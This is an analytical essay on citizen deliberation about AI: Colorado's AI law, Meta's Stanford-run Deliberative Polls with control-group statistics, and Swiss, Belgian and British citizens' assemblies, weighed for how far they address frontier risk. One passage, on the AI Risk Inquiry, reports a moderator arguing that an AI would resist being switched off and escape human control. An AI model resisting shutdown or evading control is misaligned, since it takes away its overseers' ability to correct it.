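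The act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an automated system treats people unfairly because of traits such as race or disability. Much of the burden fell on deployers, the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, they had to maintain risk management programmes, assess the effects of their systems and give consumers certain rights. These requirements are reasonable subjects for public deliberation because people can understand the trade-off. More checks might catch more unfair decisions, but they cost money and could discourage a small landlord or clinic from using a helpful system.

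The Lab's summary describes who took part and what they discussed, but not how their opinions changed. The sample sizes still limit what the poll can establish. If half of each group supports a proposal at the start, and people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference in differences would be about 9 percentage points for the national sample and about 18 for Colorado. If support for compulsory impact assessments rose by 12 points more among participants than in the control group, the difference would be distinguishable from chance only in the national poll.

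Colorado's 52 participants and 67 controls would usually be enough to detect effects as large as Norway's, which were around two thirds of a standard deviation or more. But the sample could not show that Colorado residents reacted differently from other Americans unless the gap was about 20 points. Estimates for groups within the state would be even less precise, and a Denver legislator could not use the sample to learn what her own constituents thought. If 26 of the participants were women and half of them supported a proposal, the margin of error for women's support would be 19 points in each direction.

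### What became of the Colorado AI Act

The law the participants were considering had not taken effect when they met, and its future was already uncertain. It was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law* (Wilson) reports that legislators tried to revise it in a special session in 2025, but negotiations broke down and they postponed it instead. *Senate Bill 25B-004* (Colorado General Assembly) moved the date to 30 June 2026, which gave legislators one more regular session to agree on changes.

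The changes came from a working group of organisations with a stake in the law. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes pressure on the group from the Trump administration, which had criticised the 2024 law, and from critics who blamed the law for slowing the growth of AI businesses in the state and for the technology company Palantir's decision to move its headquarters to Miami. In March 2026 the group unanimously backed a replacement. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the replacement would require organisations to tell people when they used AI for an important decision, base liability on the part that a developer or deployer had played in the harm, and have the attorney general write rules on what to tell someone after an adverse decision.

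xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the old law in April (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Senators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, four days later. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6, the Senate gave final approval by 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill went from introduction to signing in less than two weeks, which was possible only because the main interests had already settled most of their differences.

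The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out what the new law requires from 1 January 2027. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about an individual's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, healthcare or public services. Developers must give deployers documentation that includes a system's known limitations. Deployers must tell people that such a system is in use and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain in plain language what part it played. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

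Legislators had removed much of what the Stanford participants had considered. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists compulsory risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the parts they dropped. The old law relied heavily on companies looking for unfairness before it hurt anyone, while its replacement relies more on people discovering and challenging bad decisions. Someone who never applies for a job because an algorithm did not show her the advertisement may have nothing to challenge.

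The working group's influence is easy to trace because all three of its proposals that the Sun described appear in the enacted law. There is no similar record of the poll. It isn't mentioned on the legislature's page on the bill or on the attorney general's page on the rules that implement the law, Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), which records the Senate hearing on 5 May, doesn't mention it either. Of the 23 witnesses at that hearing, 21 spoke for organisations such as unions, hospitals, technology companies and civil rights groups, two spoke for themselves, and none spoke for the deliberators.

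The poll may have had an effect despite this silence. A legislator could have read the results or heard about them privately, and official summaries leave out a good deal. The Lab did have contact with politicians. According to the Hoover Institution, a co-organiser, two members of Congress attended a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the Lab helped to run in Washington in December 2025. But the legislative process was otherwise so well documented that any influence on the law should have left some sign.

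The public could still try to influence the details, because the attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and accepted written comments from anyone until 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The Lab could have submitted its findings the same way. They would have had no more formal standing than the Chamber's letter, even though the participants had been recruited to represent the public and the Chamber represents businesses.

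### From unfair decisions to frontier risk

The risk discussed in both polls was that a system would treat someone unfairly. Such harm happens to a particular person at a particular time, and people can often measure it. NAV could compare predicted sick leave with how long people actually stayed off work. Researchers could check whether a parole model makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another, and a wrongly rejected tenant could ask for a review. People can also compare each system's decisions with human ones, and they may think a machine is worth trying because officials make mistakes.

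Few of these conditions hold for catastrophic risk. There is no record of past losses of control over highly capable AI from which to calculate a rate, and human review after an adverse outcome is useless if people can no longer intervene. A Norwegian who decided that an algorithm could help a case manager was judging a narrow tool, run by an agency that answers to elected politicians. She could reasonably have become more supportive of that tool and more worried about private companies building general-purpose systems. Her increased support therefore does not show whether she was complacent about frontier AI.

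The Colorado law barely applies to frontier development. A company could train a far more capable model without owing anyone documentation under the act, as long as nobody used the model to help make the decisions the act covers. Even if the public overwhelmingly supported such a law, a government would learn little from that about whether to make developers test for dangerous capabilities before release. The duty to disclose known limitations could be extended to frontier models fairly easily, but it would not reveal dangers the developer had failed to find.

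Ordinary people can take in unfamiliar technical material and change their minds within a day, and this finding should carry over to frontier AI. But they may not focus on the parts of a subject that matter most. In the carbon dioxide study, Tvinnereim and colleagues found from transcripts that participants discussed whether each technology would work, whether it was practical and what its side effects might be, but paid little attention to scale or to how the technologies related to climate targets. A group discussing frontier AI might likewise spend its time on whether a model gives good medical advice and neglect how fast models are improving. The organisers would have to put the rate of progress on the agenda themselves.

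A poll on everyday AI could also test whether what participants learn changes their views of frontier AI. The organisers would only need to add two questions to both surveys, one on how worried people are about losing control of much more capable systems and one on whether developers should have to pass outside tests. Answering them would take each participant perhaps a minute. With Norway's sample size, such a poll would reliably detect only a fairly large effect, of about 0.4 standard deviations, but even that would have been more than anyone knew in 2022.

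## Deliberative Polls run with AI companies

Several AI companies have sponsored or joined Deliberative Polls since 2023, which gave them the chance to put their own questions about frontier AI to deliberating citizens. The best documented of these polls is the Community Forum that Meta, which trains its own language models, held in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab later ran the American poll on Colorado's law.

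In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the forum, while 1,108 others served as controls. Over a weekend, participants considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, including whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is a bot and whether it should act as a romantic partner. The polling company YouGov recruited each country's sample separately, so the forum was in effect four polls on the same questions.

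Democracy Technologies, a publication that covers digital participation, sent an observer. Participants received a 50-page information pack and attended two online sessions of about three hours each. Software moderated groups of 8 to 12 people, limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted quiet members to speak. Each day ended with a panel of six experts, who answered questions the groups had voted for. The observer heard a good deal of real discussion but also long silences, because many people did not realise they could end a turn early.

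### Learning about bias and liking AI more

Norway's poll relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Meta's forum also gave participants a five-question quiz before and after. The table shows the percentages before and after the forum for one quiz question and some of the opinions.

| | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says AI has a positive impact | 77.6 to 81.7 | 56.4 to 61.0 | 65.8 to 74.6 | 49.8 to 54.4 |
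| Agrees that chatbots copy biases in their training data | 47.7 to 50.6 | 56.2 to 60.1 | 52.6 to 63.9 | 57.3 to 69.0 |
| Agrees that chatbots may misread questions or answer wrongly | 52.0 to 50.3 | 73.2 to 77.5 | 65.6 to 68.8 | 73.7 to 73.5 |
| Knows what "hallucination" means | 25.3 to 32.7 | 39.5 to 60.0 | 29.1 to 45.5 | 34.0 to 49.6 |
| Has used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot | 62.0 to 74.3 | 61.7 to 69.0 | 64.2 to 73.6 | 59.5 to 71.3 |

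In all four countries, participants became both more aware of a limitation of AI and more favourable to it. This counts against the idea that learning about AI's flaws must turn people against it. But the figures describe whole groups, so the two changes may have happened in different people. Out of every 100 American participants, about 12 more came to agree about bias and about five more came to see AI's impact as positive. Chang and colleagues do not report whether those who learned the most were also those whose opinion of AI improved.

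The learning was also uneven. After the weekend, half of the Americans still could not define "hallucination", the usual term for facts that chatbots invent. Their agreement that chatbots sometimes answer wrongly did not change, probably because most of them already knew this. Many seem to have learned the term for a problem they had already noticed.

The rise in favourable views has several possible causes. Between the two surveys, 7 to 12 per cent of participants used a chatbot for the first time, and finding it helpful may have impressed them more than anything in the briefing. ChatGPT was also less than a year old and still spreading. Chang and colleagues give control-group results only for the proposals, so it is unclear how much of the change in the table would have happened anyway. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) later used the Meta data to study whether optimism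 rose more in some groups than in others. Arnesen had also led the Norwegian poll, in which support for AI rose too.

The question about positive impact was also narrower than it sounds. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab explains in a later report that the item combined three questions about people's everyday life, work environment and personal life. As in Norway, a favourable answer is therefore not evidence that people are complacent about frontier AI.

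### A difference in differences with real numbers

Ratings of the proposals themselves can be compared with the control group's. One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". People rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

American participants gave it an average of 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 afterwards, a fall of 0.96. The average among American controls, who had no briefing or discussion, fell by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference in differences is therefore a fall of 0.59. Without a control group, Meta would have attributed the whole fall of 0.96 to the forum and overstated its effect by about 60 per cent. The controls may have changed their ratings because of news about privacy, or because the first survey started them thinking.

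The same calculation with Chang and colleagues' figures gives these results for all four countries. Some differ by 0.01 from what the rounded averages would give.

| Country | Participants | Change | Controls | Change | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 to 4.02 | −1.06 | 5.75 to 5.85 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 to 3.23 | −0.91 | 4.43 to 3.98 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
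| Spain | 5.04 to 4.34 | −0.70 | 5.07 to 4.85 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| US | 5.11 to 4.15 | −0.97 | 5.14 to 4.77 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Opposition grew everywhere, though the German result could be due to chance. Brazil's large figure also calls for some caution, because participants there were already more opposed than the controls before the forum began.

American participants' views on chatbots that remember things depended on the terms of the proposal. When it said that users would know about the memory and could delete their chat history, support rose by 0.51 points more among participants than among controls. When it said that users would know but did not mention deletion, the difference was zero. Making this distinction shows some judgement, at least about privacy.

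Most other opinions moved much less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 items in each country. In the United States, four of the differences were statistically significant, compared with about two expected by chance. Across all four countries, 30 of 144 differences were significant, compared with about seven expected by chance, so the forum did change some minds. The result on past conversations is among the most reliable because it points the same way in every country.

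### Who gave up a weekend

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people who had signed up for its survey panels. Of these, 5,476 said they were interested in the forum. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in the control group. Of those invited, 1,545 (39 per cent) took part, and 1,108 people in the control group (74 per cent) answered the second survey.

Drawing both groups from interested people was sensible because it made the groups more alike than if the controls had been a sample of everyone. But participants had to give up about six hours of a weekend, while controls only had to fill in a second questionnaire. The participants were therefore probably keener than the controls who stayed, which could distort the comparison.

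Suppose people who follow AI news closely would have become 0.4 points warier of a proposal that month anyway, while everyone else's views would not have changed. If close followers made up 80 per cent of participants and 60 per cent of controls, the participants' average would fall by 0.32 and the controls' by 0.24. The difference in differences would be −0.08 even if the forum had no effect. This is small next to the American −0.59, so uneven turnout is unlikely to explain that result, though it could explain some of the smaller ones.

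Chang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results hold for the general population. They weighted the answers to match each population's age, gender and education, but this cannot correct for differences in curiosity about AI, and two thirds of the people YouGov interviewed had expressed no interest in coming.

The organisers could have reduced the problem at little expense by sending the second survey to everyone they had invited, not only to those who attended. They could then have compared all the invited people with all the controls, and neither group would have been selected for willingness to give up a weekend. If the Americans who stayed away changed no more than the controls did, the average effect across all the invited Americans would be about −0.24, because only 41 per cent of them attended.

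### Agents and glasses

Meta's later forums moved from chatbots to agents, which are more relevant to frontier risk because they act as well as talk. In October 2024, Meta consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, provided that users knew about it and had control.

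In November 2025 Meta joined Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal in an Industry-Wide Forum, in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's summary, *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

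Neither summary gives percentages, so support for an agent that manages someone's savings might have risen from 20 to 30 per cent with safeguards, or from 40 to 70. Support that depends on a safeguard is also justified only if the safeguard works. A user can check the amount and recipient before approving a bank transfer, but she would have far more trouble checking a long technical plan by a system more capable than she is, so her approval would protect her very little. The forum's result is a reasonable guide to what people want from a shopping assistant, but not to how they want frontier systems to be controlled.

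The Lab announced a second Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider scope. No results from it appear to have come out by early December.

Meta also held a separate forum on AI wearables, such as glasses with cameras, in November 2025. The Lab's June 2026 report on the forum's 319 American participants compares views of AI's positive impact across forums. The share with a positive view rose during the event in all ten national samples since 2023, by 1.1 to 11.8 percentage points, even in Nigeria, where 77 per cent were positive beforehand. People everywhere may start out too pessimistic about AI in their own lives. The events' materials or subject may also have contributed to the rise, and these polls cannot separate the two explanations.

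The Lab writes that positive views among Americans fell by 9.7 points between 2023 and 2025, but its table shows a fall of 7.2 points, from 54.4 per cent after the 2023 forum to 47.2 per cent after the 2025 one. With samples of 393 and 319, the margin of error on the 7.2-point difference is slightly more than 7 points, so the fall is hard to distinguish from chance.

Answers given before the events better measure how public opinion changed, because participants had not yet deliberated. The share who were positive at that stage fell from 49.8 per cent in 2023 to 38.2 per cent in 2025. Even after deliberating, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. Two years of living with AI seem to have outweighed any increase in optimism from deliberation, although the samples were different people and the Lab is inconsistent about which of the two 2025 events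 produced the latest figures.

### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023

Like Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI sought public input in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, gathered about 1,000 Americans to draft a "constitution", a set of principles for how an AI model should behave (Tech Policy Press). OpenAI gave grants called "Democratic Inputs to AI", and the first results from one of them appeared less than a week after Anthropic's announcement. By early 2024, OpenAI had also announced a team for democratic inputs (Democracy Technologies).

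In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) treat Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums as promising first steps. These were steps toward public influence over how a model behaves, not over whether to build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among the six companies in the Industry-Wide Forum two years later, so that forum had no direct connection to the developers of the strongest models.

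### What Meta did with the answers

The organisers have a good reply to the reasonable suspicion that a company's own poll will favour the company. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal, and experts with competing views answered questions. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group. The Behavioural Insights Team, which wrote the educational materials in 2023, argues that such forums are practical to run and lead to concrete recommendations, though it also sells help with running them.

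The results are better evidence that the polls were fair than the procedures are. Meta has an interest in using people's data freely, yet its participants became more opposed to chatbots that use past conversations without telling anyone. A rigged forum is unlikely to have produced that result, and a company with something to hide would not have let Stanford publish the control-group tables.

It is harder to show that the answers changed anything. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta wrote only that the public's principles "could then help inform our systems". There was no agreement beforehand on how Meta would respond, and the observer from Democracy Technologies met participants who were unsure why they were being consulted. By April 2024, Meta's teams were reviewing the findings (Meta, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community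 Forums on AI*, 2024). In March 2026, the company credited the forum with helping to shape "some of the most foundational choices" in its generative AI products (Meta, *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*).

The clearest change came from an earlier forum, on bullying in virtual reality. Meta says the forum played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist", an automatic speech detection tool, to its Horizon platform. Outsiders can confirm that the tool exists, but only Meta can know why it built the tool.

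Chatbot memory is the most plausible example for AI. In late 2024 Meta's assistant began to remember what users told it in private chats and let them delete those memories, according to ETCentric's *Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp Get Meta AI Memory Boost* (2025). After the 2023 forum, 78 per cent of American participants had favoured memory on roughly these terms. But memory makes an assistant more useful and a delete button costs little, so Meta might have done the same without the forum.

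A decision against Meta's own interests would be much stronger evidence of the public's influence. Only 43 per cent of the American participants favoured letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise answers, but 71 per cent favoured it if the user gave permission. If Meta had given up data by asking for permission where the law did not require it, and had named the forum as its reason, the public's influence would be hard to dispute.

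### Who chose the questions

Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford researchers chose the 2023 topics together, Democracy Technologies reports. The companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum wanted feedback on questions the industry was already considering as it developed agents (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*). Canning Malkin, who studies how deliberative projects set their agendas, told Democracy Technologies that governments sponsoring a deliberation put a "ceiling" on it before they select any participants. Democracy Technologies adds that private companies' involvement complicates the problem. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

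None of the proposals in Chang and colleagues' report addressed whether companies should build more capable systems, or how fast. The guiding questions of the later forums all presupposed the technology: how agents should interact with users, where people see the most value in agents, and who should decide the rules for wearables. The wearables forum looked ten years ahead, but participants were asked to imagine a future in which AI glasses were already common.

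The risks that organisers mentioned were also everyday ones. The Lab's public invitation to follow the 2023 event listed misuse, displaced workers and dependence on AI tools (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*). Participants in the wearables forum spent their time discussing who should control the glasses, although the briefing materials had defined frontier AI. The share of participants who could pick out an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 per cent, the biggest gain in the quiz.

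A company could defend this by saying that it should consult people about things it can decide, and that no single company sets the pace of AI. There is something in this, since a promise to slow down would mean little if competitors carried on. But Meta does decide how much to invest in stronger models and when to release them. It also asked whether governments should make the rules for AI glasses, which is not Meta's decision either. (After deliberating, 39 per cent of Americans said they should in public places, and 68 per cent preferred to let people decide for themselves.)

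The pace of AI development would also pass Meta's own test for a good topic. Meta looks for issues that matter to society, involve hard trade-offs or divided opinion, and have several possible solutions that reach beyond one product. Few questions about AI seem to fit this description better. The likelier obstacle to polling on it is that some of the answers would be expensive for the company running the poll.

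Ordinary pollsters have asked about AI development more directly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Respondents did not deliberate, however, and the poll combined AI development with data centre construction. People may want to treat these differently, since someone who objects to a data centre near her home may have no view about frontier models.

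Deliberation could raise or lower that 63 per cent. Participants might decide that a pause would be impossible to enforce, or they might learn how quickly earlier limits had disappeared and want a new one. Aviv Ovadya, who saw Meta's process from the inside and admired much of it, argued in an article excerpted by The Living Library that participants would need more power and agency before such a process could be truly democratic. Letting them add a question to the agenda would be a modest start. The 2023 list already had 38 proposals, so adding another would have been very little extra work for Meta.

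## Citizens' assemblies on AI: French-speaking Switzerland and others

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals, unlike the participants in Meta's forums, so they can raise the dangers of the most advanced systems even if the organisers do not. An assembly that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 is a useful case because a survey had just measured concern about these dangers in the region. Of the respondents, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

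### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot, designed the sessions. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office, inviting people to fill in a questionnaire about AI. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were interested in joining the assembly and free on all four days.

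The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and political position. This corrected some of the bias in who volunteered. Graduates made up 44 per cent of survey respondents and 49 per cent of volunteers, but 37.5 per cent of members. The weights could not correct for interest in the subject, and only about one in 40 of the people who got a letter volunteered. The members were also unusually active citizens who voted regularly.

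### From issues to proposals

Most of the teaching took place on the first two days. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL AI Center, explained AI's history, how it works, and what data, computing power and energy it needs. He also described what Swiss projects were doing. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one Green, discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an organisation that promotes technological expertise in Swiss politics.

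Members then wrote down, in small groups, the issues they thought most important. After a preference vote, they had eight clusters of issues. On the third day they merged some and dropped one as a separate theme, which left five: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible practices. Five groups each set objectives for one issue. On the last day members drafted proposals, some for society and some for policymakers, and settled disagreements by vote while an editor changed the wording on a large screen.

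EPFL counts 20 proposals, but the published text lists 19 because the fifth issue has only one proposal for society. The text gives no vote tallies, so readers cannot tell whether a proposal passed by 39 votes to 1 or by 21 to 19. In an exit survey, 39 members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average. None gave a negative rating, but a member who narrowly lost a vote on one proposal could still have been pleased with the report as a whole.

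The 19 proposals included calls to "create a new federal office for AI and new technologies" and to "tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". None mentions systems more capable than today's. The closest is a call for an independent body to audit AI's ethical compliance. That body could in principle examine frontier models, but the wording does not suggest tests for dangerous capabilities before release. A proposed task force on AI-assisted cybercrime would address a threat that grows as models improve, but as a police matter.

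The members came closer to addressing frontier risk in their preamble, which warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics to keep up. They also wanted to limit "the autonomous decision-making capacity of AI systems", but did not say who should set the limit. That phrase could cover an advanced agent acting against its users' wishes, or just a bank's software refusing a loan. They asked for lasting public funding for AI research and development, including Apertus, a Swiss open language model.

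### The survey's priorities and the assembly's

The survey asked people to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The first three percentages below come from the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The other two are estimates, because the full report gives each option's share of all answers rather than of respondents.

| Priority | Chosen by | Place in the assembly's text |
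|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 68% | Part of the fifth issue |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 41% | Parts of the fourth and fifth issues |
| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 40% | Preamble only |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | about 17% | An issue of its own |
| Equal access | about 10% | An issue shared with education |

These results don't show that four days of learning made people worry less about uncontrolled AI and more about work. The 40 members and the 734 respondents were not the same group. Even if the organisers had drawn the members at random from the respondents, the number who had chosen uncontrolled AI as a priority could easily have been anywhere from 10 to 22. The tasks also differed, since respondents picked from a short list and members had no list to start from.

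The procedure could have removed the topic without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the 40 members sat in five groups of eight, and 16 of them considered uncontrolled AI a top priority. If those 16 were spread evenly, each group would have had about three of them, and the other five could have outvoted them every time. A survey would have reported their concern as 40 per cent, but a series of majority decisions could have eliminated it. EPFL does not say which issue the members dropped on the third day, so it may not have been this one.

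The organisers could have made a better comparison. Every member had already filled in the questionnaire, so the organisers could have asked them the priorities question again, and also asked the 137 volunteers who did not take part, as a control group. The final report includes no such comparison and says only that members, on average, reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. That matches the results of the Deliberative Polls in Norway and elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence without a control group.

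### Panels in Belgium and Britain

Other assemblies started from different questions. Belgium's government convened a national panel in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. In Britain, the People's Panel on AI met during the week of the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The AI Risk Inquiry, run by the peace group Project Save the World, resembled an assembly in some ways but did not choose its members by lot.

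| | Members | Selection | Time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Weighted lottery among volunteers | Four days | Members' own priorities for AI |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Weighted lottery among volunteers | Six days over three weekends | AI's future in Europe and what leaders should focus on for five years |
| People's Panel, 2023 | 11 | People from across England | One week | AI, the summit and the events around it |
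| AI Risk Inquiry, 2025 | 15, of whom 8 attended the last session | Paid registration | Five weekly sessions | Whether AI seriously threatens humanity, and what to do |

The Belgian organisers deliberately left out how AI works. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) explains in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the organisers also asked for a broad vision instead of recommendations, partly because technical details might soon be obsolete. This was a sensible precaution, but it is hard to check whether a government has carried out a vision.

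The panel approved nine messages almost unanimously. In one, it called for global agreements on AI that include basic rules for armed conflict, citing the agreements on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. In another, it said people must remain responsible for what machines do in war. The members also suggested that the EU should be able to force companies to withdraw AI systems that break its rules. A regulator could use such a power against a dangerous frontier model, but none of the messages deals with losing control of one. The panel wanted Europe to invest more in AI and keep developing it rapidly.

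Members may avoid a subject for reasons other than thinking it unimportant. At the launch of the Belgian panel's findings, one presenter said the panel had chosen not to examine AI in defence in depth "because as citizens we are against war" (Davies, 2024, *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*). The final text has only a short passage on military AI.

Belgium also shows how poorly an assembly's text can reflect its members' opinions. The Belgian members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their worry about it fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, yet the first of the nine messages warns of lost jobs and lower pay. Perhaps members came to think that governments could manage these problems. Anyone who read only the text would probably have guessed that members had become more worried. This assembly had no control group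 either.

Of the groups with a general brief, the British panel came closest to addressing frontier risk. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists seven recommendations, including a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. The members also suggested a kind of flight recorder for AI models, with records that companies could share openly when things went wrong. Investigators could use these records after an incident with an advanced system, but the records would help little if nobody could regain control of it.

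Members also reviewed the summit and the events around it. They wanted to hear more about AI's current harms, particularly through social media, and about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". They evidently thought both present harms and catastrophic risk deserved attention. But they had been prompted to discuss AI safety by spending the week following a summit on it, and a group of 11 is too small to represent a country.

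Across these three panels, members gave catastrophic risk sustained attention only where the surrounding events were about it. They may prefer to ask for things their own authorities can deliver, and neither Switzerland nor Belgium is home to a leading frontier developer. But that cannot fully explain the pattern, because the Swiss members wanted international as well as national copyright rules, and could have asked their government to support international limits on dangerous AI in the same way.

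More local panels have even less to do with frontier development. *Citizens' jury wants more participation in AI research* describes a jury at the University of Tübingen in Germany, which presented its findings to the state's science minister in March 2025. The jury recommended secure ways to donate data, a collection point for research ideas, and a permanent jury to help make cycle paths safer.

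Putting risk on the agenda does not guarantee that participants will discuss particular dangers either. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an exercise on AI risk, participants cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also wanted to avoid relying too much on technology that people do not understand. Both concerns apply to frontier AI, but neither establishes how dangerous it is.

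### An inquiry into risk itself

The AI Risk Inquiry began in late October 2025. Its participants read articles and watched videos by AI experts before each weekly discussion. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a transcript of the last session, so readers can see how the group reached its conclusions, which they cannot do with the Swiss report.

The moderator, Metta Spencer, read out a series of questions and looked for agreement. When she came to whether AI could escape human control, she argued from instrumental convergence that a machine would resist being switched off. She named several famous researchers who take this seriously. Nobody argued the opposite at similar length.

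The group still disagreed about a pause. Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar, thought their recommendations could not work without one. Konstantin Samoilov, a former energy executive from Russia, thought a pause would be useless because bad actors would carry on in secret. Others doubted that China would take part. Nitin Sonawane, an Indian engineer, replied that he was more worried about controlling America.

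Their consensus text, in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026), describes a pause as ideal but unrealistic. Both sides could accept this wording, though it obscures how much they disagreed. The text shows more clearly that members disagreed about whether companies should publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Some hoped publication would spread power more widely, while others feared it would help people make dangerous viruses.

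The other recommendations are much more specific about frontier AI than anything from the Swiss or Belgian members. The group recommended that AI systems keep deferring to human preferences and avoid irreversible actions, and that countries agree on red lines that no developer may cross, with monitoring and penalties. So a small group without much technical training can produce detailed proposals on loss of control after five weeks. But the members had paid to join an inquiry into AI risk, and they took several of their ideas directly from the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The text doesn't show whether they could judge the experts' proposals as well as repeat them.

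Spencer clearly influenced the group in one case. She told members that she favoured a permanent global citizens' assembly on AI, then added that a moderator should not propose it. Several members immediately supported the idea, and a version of it appears in the final recommendations.

### Speakers and starting questions

The Swiss organisers supplied the main lecturer, and one of the resulting proposals names EPFL among the institutions that should receive lasting research funding. The members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This is only mildly reassuring, because people notice bias in a talk more easily than the omission of a topic, and the published programme lists no session on loss of control. Still, the lectures may not explain the proposal, since 57 per cent of respondents to the survey beforehand already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per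 cent for technology companies.

The most detailed outside account is of the Belgian panel. Petit and Oleart (2026) attended all three weekends as observers and report on them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. The speakers who introduced AI mostly described its promise in various fields, with deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) a notable exception. In one of its nine messages, the panel later asked the EU to class deepfakes as high risk. This is what one would expect if members want rules for the dangers that speakers describe, but deepfakes also worried 77 per cent of people in the Swiss survey, who had heard no speakers.

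Petit and Oleart call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that it made the public appear to approve of policies that officials and large technology companies already favoured. Their best evidence is the starting questions, which asked how AI should develop and assumed that it would. The organisers also stressed that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. They defend the exercise by saying that members picked the themes and that guest speakers responded to what members had raised. Both accounts can be true, since members who choose their own themes may still never consider whether AI should be developed.

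The nine messages only partly support the charge. Calls for more investment and faster decisions suited the technology industry, but the panel also described AI monopolies as unsustainable in the long run and suggested a robot tax to pay for training, which large technology companies are unlikely to have wanted.

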